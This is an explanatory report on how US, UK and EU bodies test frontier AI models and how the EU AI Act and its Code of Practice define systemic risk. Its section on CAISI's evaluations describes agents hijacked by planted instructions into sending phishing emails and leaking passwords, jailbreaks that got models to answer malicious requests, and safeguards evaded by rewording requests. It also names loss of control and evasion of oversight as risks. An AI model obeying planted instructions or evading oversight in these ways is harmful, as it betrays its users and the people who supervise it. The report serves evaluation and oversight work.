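# What the United States and Britain test frontier AI models for, and what the EU AI Act counts as systemic risk

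## The American, British and European bodies that test frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. The companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test them before release, and since late 2023 governments have also done some testing. Britain does this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Department of Commerce. Both study models that companies agree to share. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since August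 2026 it has been able to compel companies to give it access to their models.

### Where each body sits in government

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, gave two main reasons for the state to test models. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require sensitive national security knowledge that only a government holds. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, saying they wanted a sharper focus on crime and national security.

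The American body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that national security had served for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the third name.

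"Super intelligence" in that title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, and does not describe how capable the technology has become. At the end of September 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported a presidential order on the wording. By November the federal government was using the new term, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The change in wording presumably explains the center's new name. Its remit hardly changed, and the task list on its present page matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST still lists at least one of the center's assessments under the older initials, and CAISI remains the convenient short form for the body at any date.

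CAISI is still part of Commerce, though its line of command has become less clear. The center was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in an Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same report put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. CAISI has no permanent leader, and the head of NIST doubles as acting director. President Trump has also created a separate task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). NIST's description of CAISI does not mention the task force.

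The AI Office is about as old as the other two. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, some months before the AI Act entered into force, and placed it inside the directorate-general for digital policy. Its main job is to apply the Act, and it can test models to do so.

### What each body can require of a company

AISI cannot require companies to do anything. The UK government wrote in the institute's founding paper that it "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions, and would not set out to certify any system as safe. It relies on what companies choose to share. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Martino Lena (2026) uses this case in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* to show how much still depends on corporate discretion.

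CAISI also works through voluntary agreements with developers. A second American track opened in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order instructs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to design a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This too is voluntary, and one clause says the order must not be read as authorizing any compulsory licence or clearance. Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized the framework in August but did not release it. The White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit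 that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can interrupt access to a model through export controls. CAISI itself cannot do this, and a poor result in one of its tests has no automatic legal effect. In mid-2026 the department had export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 July that the department was lifting the controls, and they expected users to get the models back as a result.

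In Europe the position changed on 2 August 2026. The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied for a year by then, but only from that date could the Commission investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explained. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office, and four articles of the Act set them out:

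- Article 91: the Office can demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92: if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can extend to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.
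- Article 93: the Office can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk or, at the far end, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101: the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the ceiling that WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also gives.

The two ceilings on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage ceiling applies to the largest developers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a provider can be fined merely for refusing a request for information, wherever it is headquartered. But the Act does not require a company to get approval from the AI Office before offering a new model in Europe, and the Office has to build a case before it can restrict one.

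### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product someone builds around it, with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a licensed language model, the chatbot is the system. The bank's instructions and filters can make the chatbot's answers better or worse, and a test of the model alone will not detect that.

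The EU AI Act sets different duties for AI systems and general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the rule that a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine is part of the law on systems. A model's provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also handles systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems.

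Providers of most general-purpose models have only these basic duties. Providers of a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also assess and mitigate risks of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models at the time. Since that is hard to establish for each new release, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

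A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training compute is roughly six times the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

and so falls just over the line. The provider must then notify the Commission. It may argue that its model, despite the compute, lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. Compute works here as a tripwire, useful because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested anything.

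Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on the classified cyber tests. A model of modest size that is very good at breaking into computers could therefore be covered by the order but fall below the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, while a model that takes enormous compute to train but has unremarkable hacking skills could meet the EU presumption and not be covered by the order. AISI has no legal category of models to apply. Its founding paper directs it to the most advanced capabilities of the time.

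### What a test can measure

Evaluators distinguish between a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do. If a model refuses to help with something dangerous, the refusal is good evidence about its propensity, at least for requests made in that way. It is very poor evidence about its capability, because a model that doesn't know the answer may refuse in the same words as one that does. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra, it scored refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer. A capability score may therefore depend partly on how the evaluator interprets refusals.

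Government bodies often use three kinds of test. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as 200 questions on laboratory methods that a computer marks against a key. A benchmark is easy to repeat, and it allows comparison between models if everyone runs it the same way, which often does not happen. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on which CAISI sought comments in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

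In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers. A tester might disguise a forbidden request as a scene from a novel, then try another disguise if the model refuses. The UK government's founding paper proposed attacks of this kind on whole systems, as well as closer examination of single safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because a more patient attacker might succeed.

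An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the model, and 20 of 100 others complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points. Such a study comes closer than any quiz score to measuring what security officials want to know, but it takes volunteers, supervision and time. Government guidance on the method is still in draft, and NIST is taking comments on CAISI's proposed practices until 22 February 2027.

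An evaluation using any of these methods may fail to find the limit of what a system can do, as the British government acknowledged at the start. Private evaluators, to which OpenAI and Anthropic have been giving more work, face the same problem. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the field.

### What a borrowed result can tell a European regulator

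European officials need access to British or American test results before they can use them. Britain's AISI cannot report on a model it never received. American results have become harder to see. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The halt does not seem to be total, since NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction.

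Britain, the United States and the European Union belong to an international network on AI measurement, which completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Agreement on method would make a foreign body's results easier to trust, but those results would still cover only what that body had tested for.

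The EU AI Act names more kinds of harm than CAISI's remit does, so a British or American test result may give a European regulator only some of the evidence it needs. CAISI's remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", while the Commission's summary of the European duties also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If AISI found that a new model gives a novice almost no help in growing a pathogen, that finding would bear directly on one of the risks that the provider has to assess under the AI Act. It would not show whether the model ranks job applicants fairly or can change the opinions of a large number of voters.

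## What EU law counts as a systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act's definition of that term largely determines whether, for example, a company has to check how its new model ranks job applicants. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Under that procedure, providers must address four specified risks and use their own analysis to identify any others.

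### The definition, clause by clause

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one failure in a tightly connected system will bring down the rest, as when a bank collapses and takes other banks with it. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how European lawmakers adopted the term late in the negotiations on the AI Act, after the release of ChatGPT, and broadened its meaning. Many of the risks they had in mind arise from interactions between a model and society and don't involve a chain of failing institutions.

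Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several other parts of the Act but not this definition. The Act separately defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An unlikely catastrophe or a likely harm of moderate size can therefore count as a risk, but the rest of the definition in Article 3(65) narrows which risks are systemic.

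A systemic risk must be **"specific to the high-impact capabilities"** of AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An ability that was exceptional when the Act passed may therefore be ordinary now. A strict reading of "specific to" excludes any harm that an older or smaller model could do just as well. If a three-year-old model already writes convincing phishing emails, phishing would not be a systemic risk of this year's model, however much money people lose to it. A looser reading also includes harms that frontier capabilities make markedly worse.

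The experts who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter favoured the strict reading. In their statement on the final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they call specificity to frontier capabilities the core component of the definition. They had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, which suggests they did not think the wording had settled the matter. Their view does not bind the Commission or the courts. Anyone who reads the clause strictly must still give some meaning to the words "fundamental rights", which lawmakers put in the same sentence.

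**"Having a significant impact on the Union market".** This phrase appears because the Act is partly a law on the EU's internal market. The impact may come from the reach of the models, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Either is enough, so a flaw that does little damage each time might qualify if enough people use the model. Because the harm can be "reasonably foreseeable", a provider cannot wait for it to happen. The Act does not explain how injury to a right becomes an impact on a market. A biased tool wrongs even a single applicant it unfairly rejects, but it would have to reject a great many to have a significant impact on the Union market.

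**"Propagated at scale across the value chain".** The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A defect in the model, unlike one that a customer introduces into its own product, can appear in a recruitment tool, a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring program at the same time.

A risk has to satisfy all of these clauses. Discrimination passes the value-chain test easily and may well fail on specificity.

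### What recital 110 adds

A recital is an explanatory paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals do not impose duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the AI Act's recital on systemic risk. Its expressly open-ended list of risks includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

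The recital then turns to concerns that "international approaches" had identified by the time the Act was written. There are eight:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over a model that departs from human intent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- offensive cyber capabilities
- the effects of interaction and tool use, such as control of physical systems
- models that copy themselves or train other models
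- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation, and harm to privacy
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity

The recital lists bias and disinformation alongside nerve agents and hacking, without marking them as less important. It also describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach, which fits the looser reading of "specific to" better than the strict one. But the recital cannot override the binding definition in Article 3, and a provider that prefers the strict reading can point this out.

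### The long list in the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of Member State representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them.

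Even if a company signs the Code and follows every step, the Commission could still think the Act required more. The 2026 amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" because they do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a standard has complied with the law.

The chapter's account of systemic risk is in Appendix 1. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, begin with five types of risk, taken straight from the definition. They concern fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole. Then come examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they make their own list:

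- major accidents, and damage to infrastructure or sectors that society depends on
- harm to the public's mental health
- harm to particular rights: privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and free expression
- harm to non-human welfare and to the environment
- concentration of power, and threats to democratic processes or economic security
- content that is false, hateful, violent, illegal or likely to radicalise people, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent

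Parts of this go beyond recital 110, which does not mention non-human welfare or concentration of power. The 2026 amendment has since added sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the Act's prohibited practices, but that prohibition applies to AI systems and the people who use them to make such material, not to models as such.

A signatory decides whether a risk on the list is systemic by considering its nature. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Six others are not essential, but a risk looks more systemic if it grows with capability or reach, moves faster than anyone can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate damage.

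The signatory also looks at sources, the things that could cause a risk. The appendix gives a non-exhaustive list of 37. Fourteen are capabilities, such as planning over long periods or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, including "discriminatory bias", a tendency to invent facts, and "lack of performance reliability". The remaining 13 concern circumstances, such as the tools a model can use and the number of people who use it. A source creates no duty until it leads to a harm that meets the definition, so a model may have a discriminatory bias without posing a systemic risk of discrimination.

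### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter names four "specified systemic risks":

- **CBRN.** The model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to obtain or use them.
- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
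- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, every signatory has to identify these four risks for every model in the class, whether or not it thinks them likely. The company also lists other risks that could be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and identifies those it concludes are systemic. Only identified risks go on to the next stage.

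Measure 4.1 requires a company to set tiers for deciding whether each of the four specified risks is acceptable. Tiers are measurable levels of risk defined by what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. In cyber offence, a company might define one tier as helping a novice to use known attack tools and a higher one as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. For any other risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

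| Stage | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | Always | Only if the signatory's own process finds the risk systemic |
| Acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other appropriate criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Scenarios, model evaluations and estimates | Required | Required once the signatory has identified the risk |
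| Evaluation by outside experts | Required, with exceptions | Required once identified, with the same exceptions |

Once a company identifies a risk in the bottom half of the table, such as privacy or discrimination, as systemic, it must do nearly the same work as for biological weapons. It has to write scenarios, run evaluations of at least state-of-the-art quality, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model" or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Much therefore depends on the identification stage, when the company itself first judges whether a risk is systemic.

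### Large-scale discrimination, step by step

Suppose a new model screens job applications. It recommends 50 of every 100 applicants with Dutch-sounding names for interview, and 42 of every 100 equally qualified applicants with Turkish-sounding names. Recruitment firms in a dozen countries have built products on the model.

A provider would find it hard to leave discrimination out when compiling its list of risks. Signatories undertake to draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, and they must also consider incidents involving similar models and relevant information from the AI Office. The Office could therefore raise the subject with a provider by sending it a study of hiring bias.

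**Analysing the risk.** Several features point towards a systemic risk. "Discriminatory bias" and the number of users are both listed sources of such risk, and the defect spreads down the value chain to every product that relies on the model's ranking. A provider might dispute the impact on the Union market, but that would be hard with a dozen countries involved.

On specificity, however, the provider can argue that older and much weaker models show the same bias, that the bias comes from the training data, and that it does not depend on frontier capabilities. If that is right, the risk lacks an essential characteristic and the provider can lawfully drop it on this ground. The argument would be weaker for a model that runs whole recruitment campaigns on its own, from the advertisement to the rejection letter, at a scale that earlier models could not manage. The appendix also lists capabilities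 that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights among the possible sources of systemic risk, so it is hard to argue that rights harms can never be specific to advanced capabilities.

The provider has to describe its process for identifying systemic risks in a report on the model to the AI Office. It also has to keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. The reporting rules require the provider to justify the systemic risks it has identified, but don't require it to justify each risk it has rejected. The public may learn even less, because a signatory publishes only a summary of the report, and only so far as that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

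If the provider keeps discrimination on its list of systemic risks, its criteria for deciding what is acceptable matter. Tiers have to be based on capabilities, but bias is a propensity, so a provider could reasonably conclude that tiers do not fit and instead set a limit on the gap between groups. In the example, the gap is eight percentage points. The Code does not set a limit, so one company might accept that gap and another might not, provided that each can justify its criterion.

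Discrimination can come back into consideration after a model is released. Signatories undertake to report serious incidents, including infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which they must report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They then use what they learn from an incident in the next round of risk identification, after the model has already turned people down.

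Carey objects that the Act leaves private companies to make key decisions about what counts as systemic risk. Under the Code's procedure, companies do make those decisions for everything beyond the four specified risks. The procedure limits their discretion somewhat, since they have to follow set steps, interpret the appendix in good faith and open their records to the AI Office, which can now investigate. But the Office would be reviewing a judgement that the company had already made, under a definition with at least two defensible readings.

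Other parts of the Act cover some of the risks that the systemic-risk rules miss. Recruitment tools count as high-risk systems, whose providers must look for and correct bias, though the 2026 amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. Carey objects that a system outside the predefined high-risk categories may escape meaningful oversight even if a model's systemic risk leads to harm through that system. The amendment also lets providers of models process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it expressly creates no obligation to do so.

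### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination had a much stronger position in the first draft of the Code, which the Commission published on 14 November 2024 (MLex, *Draft of EU General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice published by Commission*, 2024). The draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*). Signatories would have had to base their assessment and mitigation on that list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

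| First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Specified risk |
| CBRN | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Specified risk |
| Automated AI research and development | Partly absorbed into loss of control; also a listed source |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Specified risk, in a narrower form |
| Large-scale discrimination | Example under the five types; "discriminatory bias" is a listed source |

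Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, but its definition narrowed. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft's version covered large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the oversimplification of knowledge. The final version requires "strategic distortion". If a chatbot makes up an election date and misinforms millions of people, that isn't strategic distortion. That harm now falls under false content and democratic processes in the list of examples, where a provider may or may not judge it systemic.

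Surveys on the first and second drafts received 354 and 336 responses. By March 2025, the commitment's wording had changed. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would commit to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation. The draft's preamble also cautioned that a gap in the Code would not absolve providers of their responsibility for systemic risks. The recitals of the final chapter omit that sentence, but its objectives still warn that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

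The Commission's own examples of systemic risk narrowed too. In December 2024, the European Commission's question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) listed chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". The revised version, published after the third draft appeared, kept only the weapons and loss of control. Both versions cited recital 110, which had not changed. The examples had no legal force, but they show which risks the Commission chose to emphasize.

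It is less clear why the drafters demoted discrimination. Appendix 1.4 lists "international approaches" among the things they considered in choosing the four risks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because recital 110 includes bias, disinformation and privacy among the concerns that international approaches had already identified. The drafters' strict view that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models probably explains more, since simple software can also produce discrimination. Their statement on the final text mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but does not tie them to any particular risk.

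### Performance in European languages

**Poor performance in a European language is not a listed systemic risk.** It does not appear in Article 3(65), recital 110, the Code's examples or the four specified risks. Poor performance in Latvian or Maltese, two of the EU's 24 official languages, is relevant to a provider's assessment only if the provider can connect it indirectly to a systemic risk.

One possible connection is "lack of performance reliability", which the Code lists as a source of risk. Recital 110 also names model reliability and model fairness among the influences on systemic risk. Neither text mentions languages, but a model that gives sound medical advice in English and unsound advice in Estonian is unreliable in an ordinary sense of the word. Because unreliability is only a source of risk, the provider would still have to find a resulting harm, presumably to public health,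 that meets the whole definition. Harms in small languages are less likely to meet the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, because each failure can affect fewer people. A provider would have a stronger case for acting if it added up the failures across many languages. Even then, the failures would fit the definition awkwardly, because they come from a lack of ability and the definition is built around exceptional ability.

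Markedly worse service to speakers of some languages could also be a risk to fundamental rights, because Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, among other grounds. The risk would still have to pass the same identification process as bias in hiring, and a provider could drop it at the same point.

The most direct connection is through the quality of the tests for risks that a company already has to assess. Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers also have to match the expected context of use, and safeguards have to withstand people who try to get round them. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen when asked in English but explains it when asked in Slovak, a provider that had tested only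 in English would have misjudged a specified risk, and could hardly call its evaluation valid for a product sold in Slovakia.

Samwald and colleagues' chapter therefore applies to language, but only where language affects the risk being assessed. If a provider tested its safeguards in all 24 official EU languages and found them equally sound, the chapter would not require it to test whether the model explains a tax form as well in Slovak as in English, unless the provider's own analysis had found a systemic risk there.

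## What the American and British bodies test for

The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four specified risks. CAISI and AISI work from lists that their own governments drew up. Both lists include hacking and biological and chemical misuse. The American list also covers rivalry with China, while the British one also covers crime, autonomous behaviour and the effects of AI on people and society.

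### CAISI's instructions

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI six tasks on 3 June 2025, four of which involve evaluating models. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with adversaries' systems and tracks the adoption of foreign ones. It looks for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of controlling a system from outside. It also works with other parts of government, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations.

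The instructions introduce the three security subjects with "such as", which leaves room for others, but they do not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, or loss of control over a model. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". European officials who rely on CAISI's results would therefore depend on a body that is instructed to resist some of their rules.

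President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added political content to the list. Under the plan, CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, quotes both phrases in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

### How CAISI compares Chinese and American models

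CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with AISI. The evaluations include American models for comparison.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, by planting instructions in something the agents read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions, and some sent phishing emails or passed on passwords inside the simulation. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed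 to get past refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro concentrated on capability. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

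Those choices affected the outcome. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, about the same as the American models. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a set of hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the set.

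CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated the capability and difficulty values that best explained which models had solved which tasks, then converted them to a scale where every 200 extra points of capability triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That gap makes GPT-5.5's odds roughly 13 times as high, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

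By this measure V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. The difference is a good argument for government testing with private benchmarks, but the eight-month figure measures competitiveness much more than danger. Each domain has equal weight, so cyber makes up a fifth of the score, the same as school mathematics contests. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It published no results on V4 Pro's safeguards, its help with biological misuse or its political content.

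### Safeguards, biology and chemistry

CAISI examined misuse again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Z.ai is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. These tasks had no malicious framing, and the model never refused. Its safeguards responded to how a request was worded, so an attacker could avoid them by not mentioning a malicious motive.

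CAISI tested biology with a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker than the American models', but not how much it would help someone make a weapon. Even good safeguards offer limited protection on an open-weight model, because users who run it themselves can remove its tendency to refuse.

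CAISI did its chemistry work in partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the resulting benchmark, DualChem, which has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can be used for legitimate chemistry or for poisoning people. The government chose chemistry, and Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models.

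The models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. Scale found that models were no more likely to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit, though it had expected them to be. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. The published scores measure models' answers, not what novices managed to do with them, although Scale's research lead also spoke of measuring uplift to novices. CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed four weeks later.

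### CAISI's tests of political content

CAISI's tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives are the clearest example of a published American evaluation that covers more than weapons and hacking. NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American reference models did.

In late 2025, CAISI ran a second test, on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of party talking points its answers agreed with. The share averaged about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since September, so scores from the two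 tests are not directly comparable.

These results show that a government laboratory can score political content in several languages with a repeatable method. But the method detects only agreement with one party's positions, so a model that favoured another government, or one side in a European election, could pass. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believes what the model writes.

CAISI's published evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and the later Kimi K3 contain no such scores. Khanna, relying on press reports, wrote in August 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing this information, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. CAISI may still run the tests privately. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" gives it discretion not to publish the results.

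### AISI's six domains

AISI has a longer list than CAISI. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. The second of these criteria resembles the Code's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names six domains:

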